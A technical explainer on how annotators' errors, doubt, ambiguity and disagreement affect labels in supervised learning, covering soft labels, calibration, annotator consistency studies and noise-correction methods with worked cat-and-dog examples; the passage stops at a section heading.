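# Uncertain human labels in supervised learning: how annotators' errors, doubt and hesitation are modelled, and what they do to trained models

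## What a classifier learns from a human label

Supervised classification is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to sort items into named classes from examples that come with an answer. The items may be photographs, X-rays or news stories, and there may be two classes or a thousand. Each example's answer is its label, and the person who supplies it is an annotator. The trained program, called a classifier, estimates the probability of each class for items that nobody has labelled.

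An annotator has to label a blurred photograph of an animal as either "cat" or "dog". She thinks it is about 70% likely to be a dog and would like a sharper picture, but none is available, so she chooses "dog" and moves on to the next photograph.

### Hard and soft labels

The dataset stores the annotator's answer as a row of numbers, one for each class. With cat first and dog second, "dog" becomes (0, 1) and "cat" becomes (1, 0). This is a hard label, a vector with a single one and zeros everywhere else. The entries of a soft label also sum to one, but they can be fractions. *The Weak Supervision Landscape* (Poyiadzi, Bacaicoa-Barber and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an annotator who answers "70% confident this image contains a dog". As a soft label that is (0.3, 0.7), which is also what the annotator at the screen believed.

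The classifier's output has the same form. A neural network computes a raw score for each class, and a function named softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Training compares this output, p, with the label, q. The usual measure of the mismatch, or loss, is cross-entropy:

H(q, p) = −Σₖ qₖ log pₖ

The sum runs over the classes k, and the logarithm is natural. With a hard label, every term is zero except the one for the recorded class, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives that class. The training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters in small steps, each meant to lower the average loss over the examples.

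Suppose the half-trained network gives the blurred photograph 0.4 for cat and 0.6 for dog. Against the hard label the loss is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. Against the soft label it is −0.3 ln 0.4 − 0.7 ln 0.6, or 0.63. The gap between those two figures means little in itself. What counts is how each loss changes as the network's answer moves:

| Probability the network gives to dog | Loss against (0, 1) | Loss against (0.3, 0.7) |
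|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.511 | 0.633 |
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 0.611 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.389 |

With the hard label, the loss keeps falling as the predicted probability of dog rises towards 1, whereas with the soft label it is lowest at 0.7 and rises beyond that. As Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) note in *Same Target, Different Basins*, the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the raw scores is the prediction minus the target. At a predicted probability of 0.6, the hard label therefore pushes the score for dog upwards with a strength of 0.4 and the soft label with a strength of 0.1. At 0.7, the soft label no longer pushes the score, while the hard label still pushes it upwards with a strength of 0.3.

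The soft-label column never reaches zero, and the reason leads to a second quantity that recurs throughout this literature. Cross-entropy splits into two parts, as Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) set out in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*:

H(q, p) = H(q) + D(q‖p), where H(q) = −Σₖ qₖ log qₖ and D(q‖p) = Σₖ qₖ log (qₖ / pₖ)

H(q) is the entropy of the label, a measure of how spread out it is. It is 0.611 for (0.3, 0.7) and zero for any hard label, and training does not change it. D(q‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss that comes from predicting p when the target is q. It is zero only when p equals q. For the blurred photograph, it is 0.02 when the network gives dog a probability of 0.6 and 0.78 when the network gives dog 0.99.

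The order of the two distributions in the divergence matters. In the order used here, the divergence grows without limit as the network's probability for a class that the label supports approaches zero. Both orders give zero when the distributions are equal, and the reverse order favours a single peak only when the model cannot match the target exactly. Singh and colleagues prefer the order used here, but mistakenly add that for a target of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) the reverse divergence would be lowest at the hard label (1, 0, 0), where it is about 0.51.

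### Who gives the labels, and how many of them

Specialists are expensive, so many projects buy labels from crowd workers, who sign up on an online platform and do small tasks for pay. The quality of their labels varies a great deal. For *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026), Totakura, Singh and colleagues hired workers through the platform Upwork to label 3,000 texts from each of three collections, with nine or ten workers per collection. Average accuracy was 74 per cent on news stories, 79 per cent on consumer complaints and 56 per cent on film plots, where the workers had four genres to choose from. The standard deviation in accuracy between workers on the film plots was 24 percentage points.

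Many datasets have only one label per item. *Imperfect and uncertain labels in computer vision*, a set of lecture slides by Gala, cites a 2015 article in which the share of examples seen by only one annotator is often above 90 per cent. The figure is old, but single labels remain common. When several people label the same item, the label is usually decided by majority vote. If ten annotators look at the blurred photograph and seven choose "dog", the dataset records (0, 1).

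The alternative is to keep the shares of the vote, (0.3, 0.7), as a soft label. CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, does this with more than 500,000 human judgments, or about fifty per picture. ChaosNLI, a set of sentence pairs, has a hundred annotators for each pair. Few projects can pay for that many judgments. *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* (2025) describes a cheaper approach, which is to ask a small number of annotators for richer answers, but notes that people find it hard to assign accurate probabilities.

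Majority voting reduces errors when annotators make mistakes independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. If each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, a majority vote among three is right 65 per cent of the time, and among eleven about 75 per cent. But if the blur makes this particular cat look like a dog, so that each annotator has a 60 per cent chance of being wrong, a majority vote among eleven is wrong about 75 per cent of the time. Hanada and Futami (2026) note in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* that averaging and majority voting do not necessarily remove annotators' errors. In the Upwork data, Totakura and colleagues count 89 news stories out of 3,000 that every worker labelled incorrectly, so no way of counting the votes could recover the right class for those stories.

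Voting also discards the split, and here the culprit is the collapse to one answer rather than the zeros and ones themselves. Take the ten votes on the blurred photograph and, each time the picture comes up in training, draw one vote at random and use it as a hard label. Seven times in ten the loss is −log of the probability for dog, and three times in ten it is −log of the probability for cat. The average is

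0.7 × (−log p_dog) + 0.3 × (−log p_cat),

which is exactly the soft-label loss. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh prove this for any number of classes. The single steps are noisier. With the network at 0.6, a vote for dog pushes the score for dog up by 0.4 and a vote for cat pushes it down by 0.6, but the average is still a push of 0.1 upwards. The same reasoning applies across pictures. If a network sees a thousand blurred photographs that it cannot tell apart, and 700 of them carry the label "dog", the prediction with the lowest average loss is 0.7.

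### What an annotator is able to enter

How much of an annotator's opinion is recorded depends on the labelling form. Poyiadzi and colleagues ask whoever designs the task whether annotators may leave an item blank, name more than one class or give probabilities, and how many annotators will see each item. A plain two-button form allows none of those three responses.

In one recent project, Totakura and colleagues asked workers for at most one label per item and told them to enter 0 if they were unsure. Workers entered 0 on 3 to 8 per cent of items. On the film plots, they entered it about 3 per cent of the time and were wrong on roughly four items in ten, so giving people a way to express doubt does not guarantee that they will use it when they should.

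*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) asks annotators whether a statement follows from a sentence or a picture, contradicts it, or does neither. One item pairs a little girl running on a beach with the statement that there is a two-year-old girl. As well as choosing a label, annotators explain their choice and rate their confidence from 1 to 6. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) instead asks a separate question about each class, with the answers "yes", "no" and "unsure". This is meant to show which classes annotators are unsure about without forcing them to invent a number.

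For the annotator who leans seven to three towards dog, the forms leave quite different traces:

| Form of the question | What she might leave in the dataset |
|---|---|
| Cat or dog | dog |
| Cat, dog, or 0 if unsure | dog or 0, depending on how much doubt she thinks "unsure" requires |
| A label and a confidence from 1 to 6 | dog, 4 |
| Yes, no or unsure for each class | cat: unsure; dog: unsure |
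| Any number of classes | cat and dog |
| A probability for each class | 0.3 and 0.7 |

How the question is asked can change a label's class as well as its confidence. Gala contrasts two ways of labelling images. Annotators either see a grid of pictures and select all those that show a given thing, or see a single picture and choose what it shows. Annotators working on ImageNet, a large and widely used photograph collection, gave significantly different answers under the two designs, so their labels depended partly on the question as well as the photograph.

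### The annotator as oracle

In active learning, the training program chooses which photographs to have labelled, instead of someone choosing them in advance as in the set-up so far. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes the usual loop. The program starts with a small labelled set and a large unlabelled pool. It trains a classifier on the labelled set, scores the items in the pool by how informative their labels would be, sends the highest-scoring one or few to an annotator, adds the answers to the labelled set, and trains again. The most familiar score is the classifier's uncertainty, so the program picks the item whose label the current classifier is least certain about. In a toy problem with 400 points in two classes, Settles obtained an accuracy of 0.7 from 30 labelled points picked at random and 0.9 from 30 picked by uncertainty.

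This literature calls the annotator an oracle. The term comes from the theory of computation, where an oracle is an imaginary black box that answers any question of a certain kind in a single step. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) gave learning algorithms access to several kinds of oracle. The simplest takes an item and returns yes or no, according to whether the item belongs to the concept. That answer is correct by definition, which is a sensible assumption in a theorem, but Angluin already doubted that a human expert could answer some of the harder kinds of question correctly. *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (2025) still describes labels as coming from an oracle, "usually human experts", and Totakura and colleagues observe that conventional active learning assumes the oracle is never wrong.

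The assumption conflicts with the method, because a program that selects the examples its classifier finds hardest may well pick the blurred photographs, which are hard for people too. Settles describes an extreme case from 1992, in which the program generated its own images of handwritten characters for human annotators to label. Many of the images were hybrids with no recognisable symbol in them.

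### Calibration

Probabilities from a classifier or a person are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the predictions are correct. If a calibrated classifier gives many photographs an 80 per cent probability of showing a dog, about 80 per cent of them do. An annotator is calibrated if she is right about 70 per cent of the time when she says she is "70 per cent sure". Calibration differs from accuracy, because a classifier that gives every photograph a 50 per cent probability of showing a dog is perfectly calibrated on a collection of half cats and half dogs, yet cannot tell them apart.

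The standard summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. Write p for the predicted probability of dog. Then

ECE = E[ |P(dog | p) − p| ],

the average distance between the prediction and the true frequency of dogs among the items that receive it. Since few items receive exactly the same prediction, the usual estimate sorts predictions into M bins, such as 0.7 to 0.8 and 0.8 to 0.9, and compares averages within each bin:

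ECE ≈ Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |ȳₘ − p̄ₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of items in bin m, n is the total, ȳₘ is the share of dogs in the bin and p̄ₘ is the average prediction. Suppose one bin has 100 photographs with an average prediction of 0.8, and 70 of them are dogs. Another has 100 photographs with an average prediction of 0.6, and 65 are dogs. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.075. With more than two classes, the version in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) uses only the class with the highest predicted probability, and compares that probability with how often the class is correct.

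Binning can hide errors. For example, half the items in a bin might get a prediction of 0.75 when the true frequency is 0.85, and the other half a prediction of 0.85 when the true frequency is 0.75. The average prediction and the average true frequency are both 0.80, so the measured gap is zero, although every prediction is off by 0.10. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) warns that the binned estimate is biased and depends strongly on the number of bins, so small differences between published figures for expected calibration error (ECE) deserve little weight.

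Calculating the measure also requires knowing which photographs really show dogs, and in practice that information comes from another human label. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) reports an error of 0.036 for a classifier trained on hard labels when majority votes are treated as the truth. The same classifier has an error of 0.090 on a version of the measure that uses the spread of answers from 100 annotators.

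### A guess and a certainty leave the same record

A second photograph shows a spaniel in daylight, in perfect focus. The annotator presses "dog" without hesitation, and the dataset records (0, 1), the same as for the blurred one. For any given prediction, the two labels produce the same loss and the same adjustment to the scores. According to Gala, the typical pipeline treats every label as 100 per cent correct and as the only valid answer.

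More annotators help only if their answers differ. A majority vote stores a ten-to-nil split and a six-to-four split as the same label. Keeping the vote shares separates those two cases, but it can still miss doubt that all the annotators share. If ten annotators each think a blurred photograph is 70% likely to show a dog, and each has to choose one label and gives her best guess, all ten choose "dog". Even the soft label made from their votes is then (0, 1), with all the weight on dog. A clear photograph of a spaniel would get the same label, so anyone who later opens the file can't tell which of the two unanimous votes consists of guesses.

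## Error, doubt, imprecision, ambiguity and disagreement

Researchers often file everything that is wrong with a label under "noise" or "uncertainty". Those two words cover at least five different things, and each belongs to a different part of the labelling process:

| Notion | Property of | Meaning | The blurred photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | the record | The recorded label differs from the correct one | The file says "dog" and the animal was a cat |
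| Doubt | the annotator | She gives more than one class a real chance of being right | She thinks it is 70% likely to be a dog |
| Imprecision | the answer | It names several classes without choosing | "Cat or dog" |
| Ambiguity | the item | It supports more than one class even for a careful expert | A vet could not be sure either |
| Disagreement | the group | Different annotators give the item different labels | Seven say "dog", three say "cat" |

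A label can be an error only if there is a correct label. When annotators are asked whether the animal in a photograph is a cat or a dog, one answer is correct, even if nobody can now find out which. But there may be no correct answer to whether a joke is offensive. In that case, "error" needs another meaning, such as a label that the annotator would take back.

Doubt and imprecision are easy to confuse because both leave the question partly open. Martin, in *DRUID*, a set of slides on crowdsourcing, distinguishes them using the example of a search for a missing aeroplane in satellite pictures of the ocean. "Many debris" is imprecise and "ten debris" is precise, while an exact position for the aeroplane is precise but uncertain if the weather was bad. An annotator can also be sure of an imprecise answer ("a cat or a dog, certainly not a rabbit") or only half believe a precise one.

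Ambiguity is a property of the item, whether or not the annotator feels doubt. An annotator may doubt her label for an unambiguous photograph because she does not know the animal's breed. Readers of an ambiguous sentence often notice only its more common meaning, so they feel no doubt, and if they all read it that way, they do not disagree either.

### Definitions from linguistics and from statistics

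*Representation Problems in Linguistic Annotations* (Beck, Booth and colleagues, 2020), written for linguists who annotate collections of texts, many of them historical, distinguishes ambiguity, uncertainty, error and bias. Ambiguity is a property of the data: linguistic material is ambiguous if it in principle allows more than one interpretation. In "his stupidly missing the penalty", for example, "missing" acts as a noun after "his" and as a verb with its adverb and object, and further study will not make it one or the other. Uncertainty arises when an annotator sees several interpretations and lacks the knowledge or information to choose between them. Errors occur in the annotations or are already in the source text, and bias is a property of the annotation system as a whole.

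Beck and colleagues use their fifth term, variation, for one meaning that appears in several forms, such as the old German spellings "chind" and "kynt" for "child". In machine learning, however, "human label variation" means that different people label the same item differently. Beck and colleagues have no separate entry for that, or for imprecise answers.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, start from survey research and psychological testing, where an observed answer is a true value plus error. For annotator i, item j and occasion t, they write

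observed label ~ f(μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, βⱼ, ρᵢ, σᵢⱼₜ)

Here μⱼ is the item's shared meaning, and δᵢⱼ is the annotator's stable departure from it. The term βⱼ is the item's difficulty, ρᵢ represents the annotator's habits across all items, and σᵢⱼₜ is momentary noise from causes such as tiredness or distraction. The function f maps these terms to one of the available classes. If the task has a single correct answer for everybody, δᵢⱼ drops out.

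Both schemes attribute some labelling problems to the item and some to the annotator. Chew and colleagues also account for well-informed annotators who consistently read an item differently from their colleagues, whom Beck and colleagues could only class as uncertain, mistaken or biased. But Chew and colleagues' equation has no term for doubt, so it treats a guess and a confident answer the same way, and their analysis left out "I don't know" answers. Their βⱼ also covers more than ambiguity, since a long technical text can be hard to label and still have only one defensible answer.

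### A lucky guess, a confident mistake and two people at 70 per cent

An annotator who has no idea whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog will be right about half the time. When she is right, checking her label against the true class reveals no error, even though she was completely unsure. In Beck and colleagues' terms this is uncertainty without error, whereas Chew and colleagues' model receives one correct answer.

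A confident mistake is the reverse, and a search for low-confidence labels will miss it. The remedy depends on the cause. An annotator who misunderstood the instructions will repeat the mistake, so it belongs to ρᵢ, while a mistake made by pressing the wrong button belongs to σᵢⱼₜ. The individual version of the framework measures each annotator against what she still endorses, so a label she would defend when challenged does not count as an error under that version.

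Suppose a vet labels a picture of a sledge dog "husky, 70 per cent" because the picture is blurred. A novice gives the same label to a sharp picture because she does not know how huskies differ from malamutes. The soft labels are identical, and both people may be well calibrated, but their doubt has different causes. A short lesson on the two breeds would bring the novice close to certainty but would not help the vet, who needs a better picture. Choosing between these remedies requires recording who gave the label, or why she was unsure, along with the number.

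### A confident split and a doubtful consensus

Suppose ten annotators label a clear photograph of a cat and a dog, on a form that allows only one label. Five are sure the answer is "dog" and five are sure it is "cat". Another ten label a very blurred photograph, and each thinks it is 51 per cent likely to show a dog. All ten vote "dog", although each is almost undecided. Their votes would be the same if each thought a dog was 70 per cent likely.

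The obvious repair is to collect probabilities and average them, but this fails too. Write qᵢ for annotator i's probabilities and q̄ for the average over n annotators. With the entropy H and the divergence D from the previous section,

H(q̄) = (1/n) Σᵢ H(qᵢ) + (1/n) Σᵢ D(qᵢ‖q̄)

The entropy of the average is the annotators' average doubt plus a measure of how far their beliefs lie apart. If "sure" means 99 per cent, the two groups come out as follows:

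| | Confident split | Doubtful consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for dog and cat | 5 and 5 | 10 and 0 |
| Entropy of the vote shares | 0.693 | 0 |
| Average probability of dog | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Entropy of that average | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Part due to individual doubt | 0.056 | 0.693 |
| Part due to disagreement | 0.637 | 0 |

Counting votes makes the doubtful group look certain, and averaging the probabilities makes the two groups look alike. Distinguishing them requires the ten separate probabilities. The distinction matters because the confident group needs a form that accepts two labels, while the doubtful group needs a sharper photograph.

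Real annotators will not all be exactly 51 per cent sure of "dog". Suppose their beliefs are normally distributed around that figure, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. Then about 58 per cent of them say "dog", and the split vote shows some of their doubt. If their beliefs are centred on 70 per cent with the same spread, practically everyone says "dog", even though they are still unsure. Disagreement should therefore reflect doubt when the average belief is near 50 per cent but not elsewhere, so the two are probably only loosely related.

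### How far doubt and disagreement go together

In *Emotion Ratings*, Troiano, Padó and Klinger (2021) had three annotators mark 700 sentences as emotional or neutral and rate their confidence from 1 to 3. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was about 0 for answers at the lowest confidence level, 0.03 at the middle one and 0.39 at the highest. Confidence also rose with the strength of the emotion, with correlations of 0.50 to 0.64 depending on the annotator, so part of the link between confidence and agreement may be that plainly emotional sentences are easy to label.

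Troiano and colleagues then changed every "emotional" label given with less than full confidence to "neutral". The number of sentences with unanimous labels rose from 392 to 486, but only because more sentences became unanimously neutral. The number that all three annotators called emotional fell from 304 to 56.

Five annotators judged each item for *In the Eye of the Beholder*. On items that used a text rather than a picture, their average confidence was 5.39 out of 6 when all five agreed and 4.67 when they split three to two. Confident annotators evidently often disagree. The crowdsourcing experiment in *Modeling Ambiguity with Many Annotators and Self-Assessments of Annotator Certainty* (2020), with 30 votes on each of 960 items, also found a correlation between confidence and agreement, but many ambiguities became apparent only when several people answered.

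Doubt and disagreement can also show no clear link. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), three annotators scored texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective) and said how certain they were. The correlation between their total confidence and the size of their disagreement was −0.09, which was not statistically significant. One annotator scored 391 of the 1,000 texts exactly 0, and another annotator scored 234 exactly 100. People who use a scale so differently can disagree widely while each is sure of their own score, so asking how certain they are does not reveal this kind of disagreement.

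Signs of effort, such as response time, can't replace annotators' votes either. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), three annotators made each scoring decision. Their response times correlated with disagreement, but also reflected differences in how much they deliberated when they all agreed.

### Whether an annotator gives the same answer twice

Annotators do not always repeat their own answers, though people who compare annotators usually assume they would. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, tested this on four language tasks, using 50 items per task on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Sixteen crowd workers labelled all the items, then labelled them again two weeks later. They matched their own earlier labels 74.2 per cent of the time and other people's labels 66.7 per cent of the time.

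Two different people disagreed on 33.3 per cent of labels, and one person disagreed with her own earlier label on 25.8 per cent. Sixteen copies of a single, equally inconsistent annotator would therefore have produced about three quarters of the disagreement. This is a rough estimate, since some workers may have remembered their answers and others may have changed their minds for good reasons, and less contentious items would presumably give higher consistency. Even so, annotators may split on an item without holding different viewpoints.

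Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that the two measures together would separate subjective items, where people disagree with others but not with themselves, from ambiguous or difficult ones, where they do both. The idea is sensible but has no support so far. To test it, two researchers sorted the items by hand into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, but these categories did not explain the annotators' agreement scores. The researchers also agreed little with each other, scoring from 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task.

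Gailit and colleagues asked their three annotators to rescore 250 texts after four months, 220 of them chosen because the first scores were far apart. Two annotators returned. Their new scores correlated with their own old ones at 0.579 and 0.419, and with each other's new ones at 0.678. Texts chosen for an extreme first result tend to get a less extreme one the second time, whoever scores them, so these correlations don't show that people agree better with a colleague than with themselves. One annotator also suspected that a run of subjective texts had made her score the next one as more objective, which is momentary noise in Chew and colleagues' sense.

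A smaller check in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found similar figures for exact repeats. Annotators rated the similarity of pairs of responses on a five-point scale. Of 24 repeated ratings, 16 to 19 matched the originals exactly, depending on the aspect of similarity, and the rest differed by one point. A coarse scale can therefore make small variations in judgement look like changes of mind.

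Such checks are rare. Abercrombie and colleagues found reports of them in 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics, and very few of the practitioners interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) had done one. Asking an annotator to label the same item again would not reveal all doubt either. One who is steadily 70 per cent sure will say "dog" every time, whereas one whose belief hovers around 51 per cent, with the five-point scatter used above, would repeat her answer only about half the time.

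### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

Machine learning researchers also divide uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even for a perfect model. Gala defines it as present whenever P(Y | X = x), the probability distribution of the labels Y for a given input x, has an entropy above zero.

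The five notions do not fit neatly into these two categories. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) treats disagreement as a sign of uncertainty inherent in the event, and annotators' confidence and reliability as signs of uncertainty in the measurement, but three cases contradict this division. The ten annotators at 51 per cent all agree, although their picture is about as uncertain as it could be. The ten who split over the cat and the dog disagree as much as they can, although everything in their picture is plain to see. The vet's low confidence comes from the photograph, not from any fault in her judgement.

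The boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty also depends on the point of view. Suppose a hundred novices label the sharp picture of the sledge dog, and 70 of them say "husky". Their doubt is epistemic, since a lesson would resolve it, but for a classifier that learns from their labels it is aleatoric, because more labels from the same people would come in the same proportions. Errors enter P(Y | X = x) in the same way if Y is the recorded label. Gala accordingly calls aleatoric uncertainty irreducible only while the data-generating process stays fixed, and lists a less noisy sensor and more careful annotators among the ways to reduce it.

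Some epistemic uncertainty, however, cannot be removed by spending more on annotation. In *Annotation Uncertainty in the Context of Grammatical Change*, Merten, Wever and colleagues (2021) attribute part of the uncertainty in annotating historical texts to ambiguities and overlapping categories in the language itself. Another part is epistemic, because annotators lack a native speaker's knowledge, as Beck and colleagues point out. Nobody can supply that knowledge for a stage of a language that is no longer spoken.

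### Separating error from legitimate variation

Disagreement can come from mistakes or from defensible differences, and a dataset builder would like to delete only the mistakes. To do this, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, asked annotators to review their own labels. Four people labelled 500 sentence pairs as "follows", "contradicts" or "neither". They could give a pair several labels and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each, 1,933 in all. At least a month later, each annotator read everyone's explanations, with names removed, and judged whether each one made sense. A label counts as an error if the annotators who gave it rejected all their own explanations for it.

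According to one text, a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents. Annotators had to judge the statement that preprints can cost as much as $5. One answered "follows" and another "contradicts", but both later rejected their own explanations. That left "neither", which two people had chosen because the text gives no maximum price. However, two of the three colleagues accepted the explanation for "contradicts", so a rule based on peers' judgments would have kept that label even though the annotator who chose it had abandoned it.

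When annotators checked their own explanations, they upheld 88.6 per cent of them. Of 878 distinct labels, 749 survived and the other 129, or 15 per cent, were counted as errors. Agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.35 to 0.50, and to 0.69 for labels that most peers accepted. Some of that rise follows from the method, because removing labels that people reject leaves the ones they share. The average item still had 1.5 labels after the self-check, and Weber-Genzel and colleagues regard this remaining variation as legitimate.

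The test misses a mistake if the annotator still believes the label is correct. An annotator who has just read her colleagues' reasons may also withdraw a label because they persuaded her, not because it was a mistake. The 500 items came from a collection of pairs with known disagreement, so the 15 per cent figure cannot be assumed to hold for datasets in general.

Counting votes was a mediocre way of finding these errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels from most to least suspicious and scored each ranking by average precision. A random order scores 14.7 per cent. Ranking labels by how few of the four annotators had chosen them scored 40.8 per cent, while using the votes of 100 crowd workers scored 32.5 per cent. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 31.3 per cent with access to the explanations, and fellow annotators' judgments scored 46.5 per cent.

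Chew and colleagues tried their framework on the same dataset. When they took the consensus label as the truth, ambiguity multiplied the odds of an error by 9.05, raising an average annotator's probability of error from about 6 to 35 per cent. When they took each annotator's later self-assessment as the truth, ambiguity multiplied the odds of an error by 0.68. They conclude that annotators found their own readings of ambiguous items coherent, and that a separate truth for each annotator describes the dataset better than a single shared one.

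Both figures should be treated with caution. Chew and colleagues call an item ambiguous if annotators accepted more than one label for it. Only one of those labels can be the consensus, so anyone who gave another is counted as wrong by definition. When the annotator who gave a label also accepts it, the item is more likely to count as ambiguous and her label is less likely to count as an error. The estimate of momentary noise is weaker still, because no one labelled anything twice. Its two "occasions" are two ways of scoring the same label against the consensus. Chew and colleagues also warn that two annotators who regularly accept each other's answers may share a shortcut rather than a point of view.

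Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, look for legitimate variation between groups of annotators, such as men and women or different age groups. Their model gives every item one true label per group. The probability that annotator i gives the label a is

θᵢ · [a = T] + (1 − θᵢ) · ξᵢ(a)

where T is the true label for her group and the bracket is 1 if a equals T and 0 otherwise. Her competence θᵢ is the chance that she reports T, and ξᵢ describes what she enters the rest of the time, which Ivey and colleagues call spam.

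In simulations where a minority group made up one fifth of the annotators, NUTMEG's estimates of annotator competence correlated with the true values at 0.81, against 0.58 for MACE, an older model that assumes one true label per item. The simulated annotators behaved as NUTMEG assumes, so real annotators would probably be harder to model. Smaller groups also need more labels per item. Five labels per item gave 92 per cent accuracy for a group that made up 30 per cent of the annotators, but a group of 10 per cent would have needed more than fifteen.

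Classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's answers better on real ratings of politeness than classifiers trained on majority votes, MACE's labels or the raw ratings. There was no significant difference on offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues read the offensiveness examples and found most of them highly subjective, such as encouragement in vulgar language, with no systematic split between the groups. NUTMEG treats any departure from an annotator's own group as spam, whether the annotator slipped, guessed or had a reason. It would infer two correct labels from the confident split between cat and dog only if the two sides belonged to different groups, and it would rate the ten annotators who were 51 per cent sure as competent and in agreement.

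## The annotator as a source of random errors and refusals

NUTMEG and MACE build on the simpler idea that every item has one correct class, and an annotator reports either that class or, sometimes, another. Dawid and Skene (1979) applied this idea in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to patients' medical records, which contain errors and for which the true answers may be unknown. Angluin and Laird (1988) brought a simplified version into learning theory, in which every label has the same probability, below one half, of being flipped.

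The idea is useful because someone who knows how often annotators make each kind of mistake can undo the average effect of those mistakes without identifying the wrong labels.

### The transition matrix

Write Y for an item's correct class and Ỹ for the recorded one. The transition matrix T has a row for each correct class and a column for each recorded class:

Tᵢⱼ(x) = P(Ỹ = j | Y = i, X = x)

Each row sums to one. An annotator who gets a fifth of the cats and a fifth of the dogs wrong has this matrix:

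| Correct class | Recorded as cat | Recorded as dog |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Dog | 0.2 | 0.8 |

In uniform, or symmetric, noise, every wrong label is equally likely. With K classes and an error rate of ε, the diagonal entries of the label transition matrix are 1 − ε and all the others are ε/(K − 1). An annotator who mislabels a cat is therefore as likely to choose "lorry" as "dog".

Under class-dependent noise, the rows of the matrix can differ, but the same matrix still applies to every item. In an example from Gala, annotators record 40 per cent of docks as rocks and never record a rock as anything else. Under item-dependent noise, the matrix changes with x, so a blurred image of a dog can be more likely to be mislabelled than a sharp one. Gala also lists statisticians' names for the three types: noisy completely at random, noisy at random and noisy not at random.

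Suppose that dogs make up 90 per cent of all the photographs that look like a particular one, and that the noise is uniform at 20 per cent. The share of those photographs with the label "dog" is then

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

A classifier trained on a large number of these labels will converge to 0.74. Subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 0.6 recovers the true figure of 0.9.

The general rule for two classes comes from Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*. Let ρ_dog be the share of dogs that annotators record as cats, and ρ_cat the share of cats that they record as dogs. If η is the true probability of dog, the probability of the label "dog" is

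η̃ = ρ_cat + (1 − ρ_dog − ρ_cat) · η

Uniform noise moves every probability towards one half but never past it. A classifier trained on enough of these labels would still choose the right class, though with too little confidence. Unequal error rates can make it choose the wrong class. If annotators call 40 per cent of dogs cats and 10 per cent of cats dogs, a picture with a true dog probability of 0.7 gets the label "dog" only 45 per cent of the time, and the classifier chooses "cat". It would choose "dog" only where the true dog probability was above 0.8.

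### Training on a corrected loss

Natarajan and colleagues correct the loss during training instead of adjusting the probabilities afterwards. Let ℓ(p, dog) be the ordinary loss of a prediction p when the label is "dog". For a photograph with the recorded label "dog", they replace it with

ℓ̃(p, dog) = [(1 − ρ_cat) · ℓ(p, dog) − ρ_dog · ℓ(p, cat)] / (1 − ρ_dog − ρ_cat)

and they swap the two classes for a photograph with the label "cat". On average over the annotator's random errors, the corrected loss equals the ordinary loss against the correct label.

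With 20 per cent uniform noise between two classes, annotators label a dog "dog" 80 per cent of the time and "cat" 20 per cent of the time. If a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, its ordinary loss is 0.105 when the label is "dog" and 2.303 when it is "cat". The corrected losses are −0.627 and 3.035. Weighted by how often each label occurs, they average 0.8 × (−0.627) + 0.2 × 3.035 = 0.105, the same as the ordinary loss with the correct label.

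The correction also increases variability. The divisor is 0.6 here, but would be 0.1 if annotators were wrong 45 per cent of the time, which would magnify random fluctuations in the labels six times as much. The guarantees proved by Natarajan and colleagues weaken at the same rate, so noisier labelling requires more labels. When the researchers flipped 40 per cent of the labels in an artificial dataset, their methods were still more than 88 per cent accurate.

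Their second method changes only the weight of each class. With the unequal error rates above, mistakes on photographs labelled "dog" get a weight of 0.65 and those on photographs labelled "cat" get 0.35, because "cat" labels are more likely to be wrong. This moves the classifier's switching point from a true probability of 0.8 back to 0.5.

A third approach, forward correction, applies the transition matrix to the network's prediction before computing the loss, and leaves the labels and the loss function unchanged. A prediction of 0.9 becomes 0.74, which is then compared with the recorded labels. The network can match those labels only if its prediction before the matrix is applied is the true probability.

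All three methods need the error rates. Natarajan and colleagues assume in their theory that the learner knows these rates, but in their experiments they treated the rates as settings to tune. A project with one label per photograph and no verified answers cannot measure them directly.

### Estimating the errors without the answers

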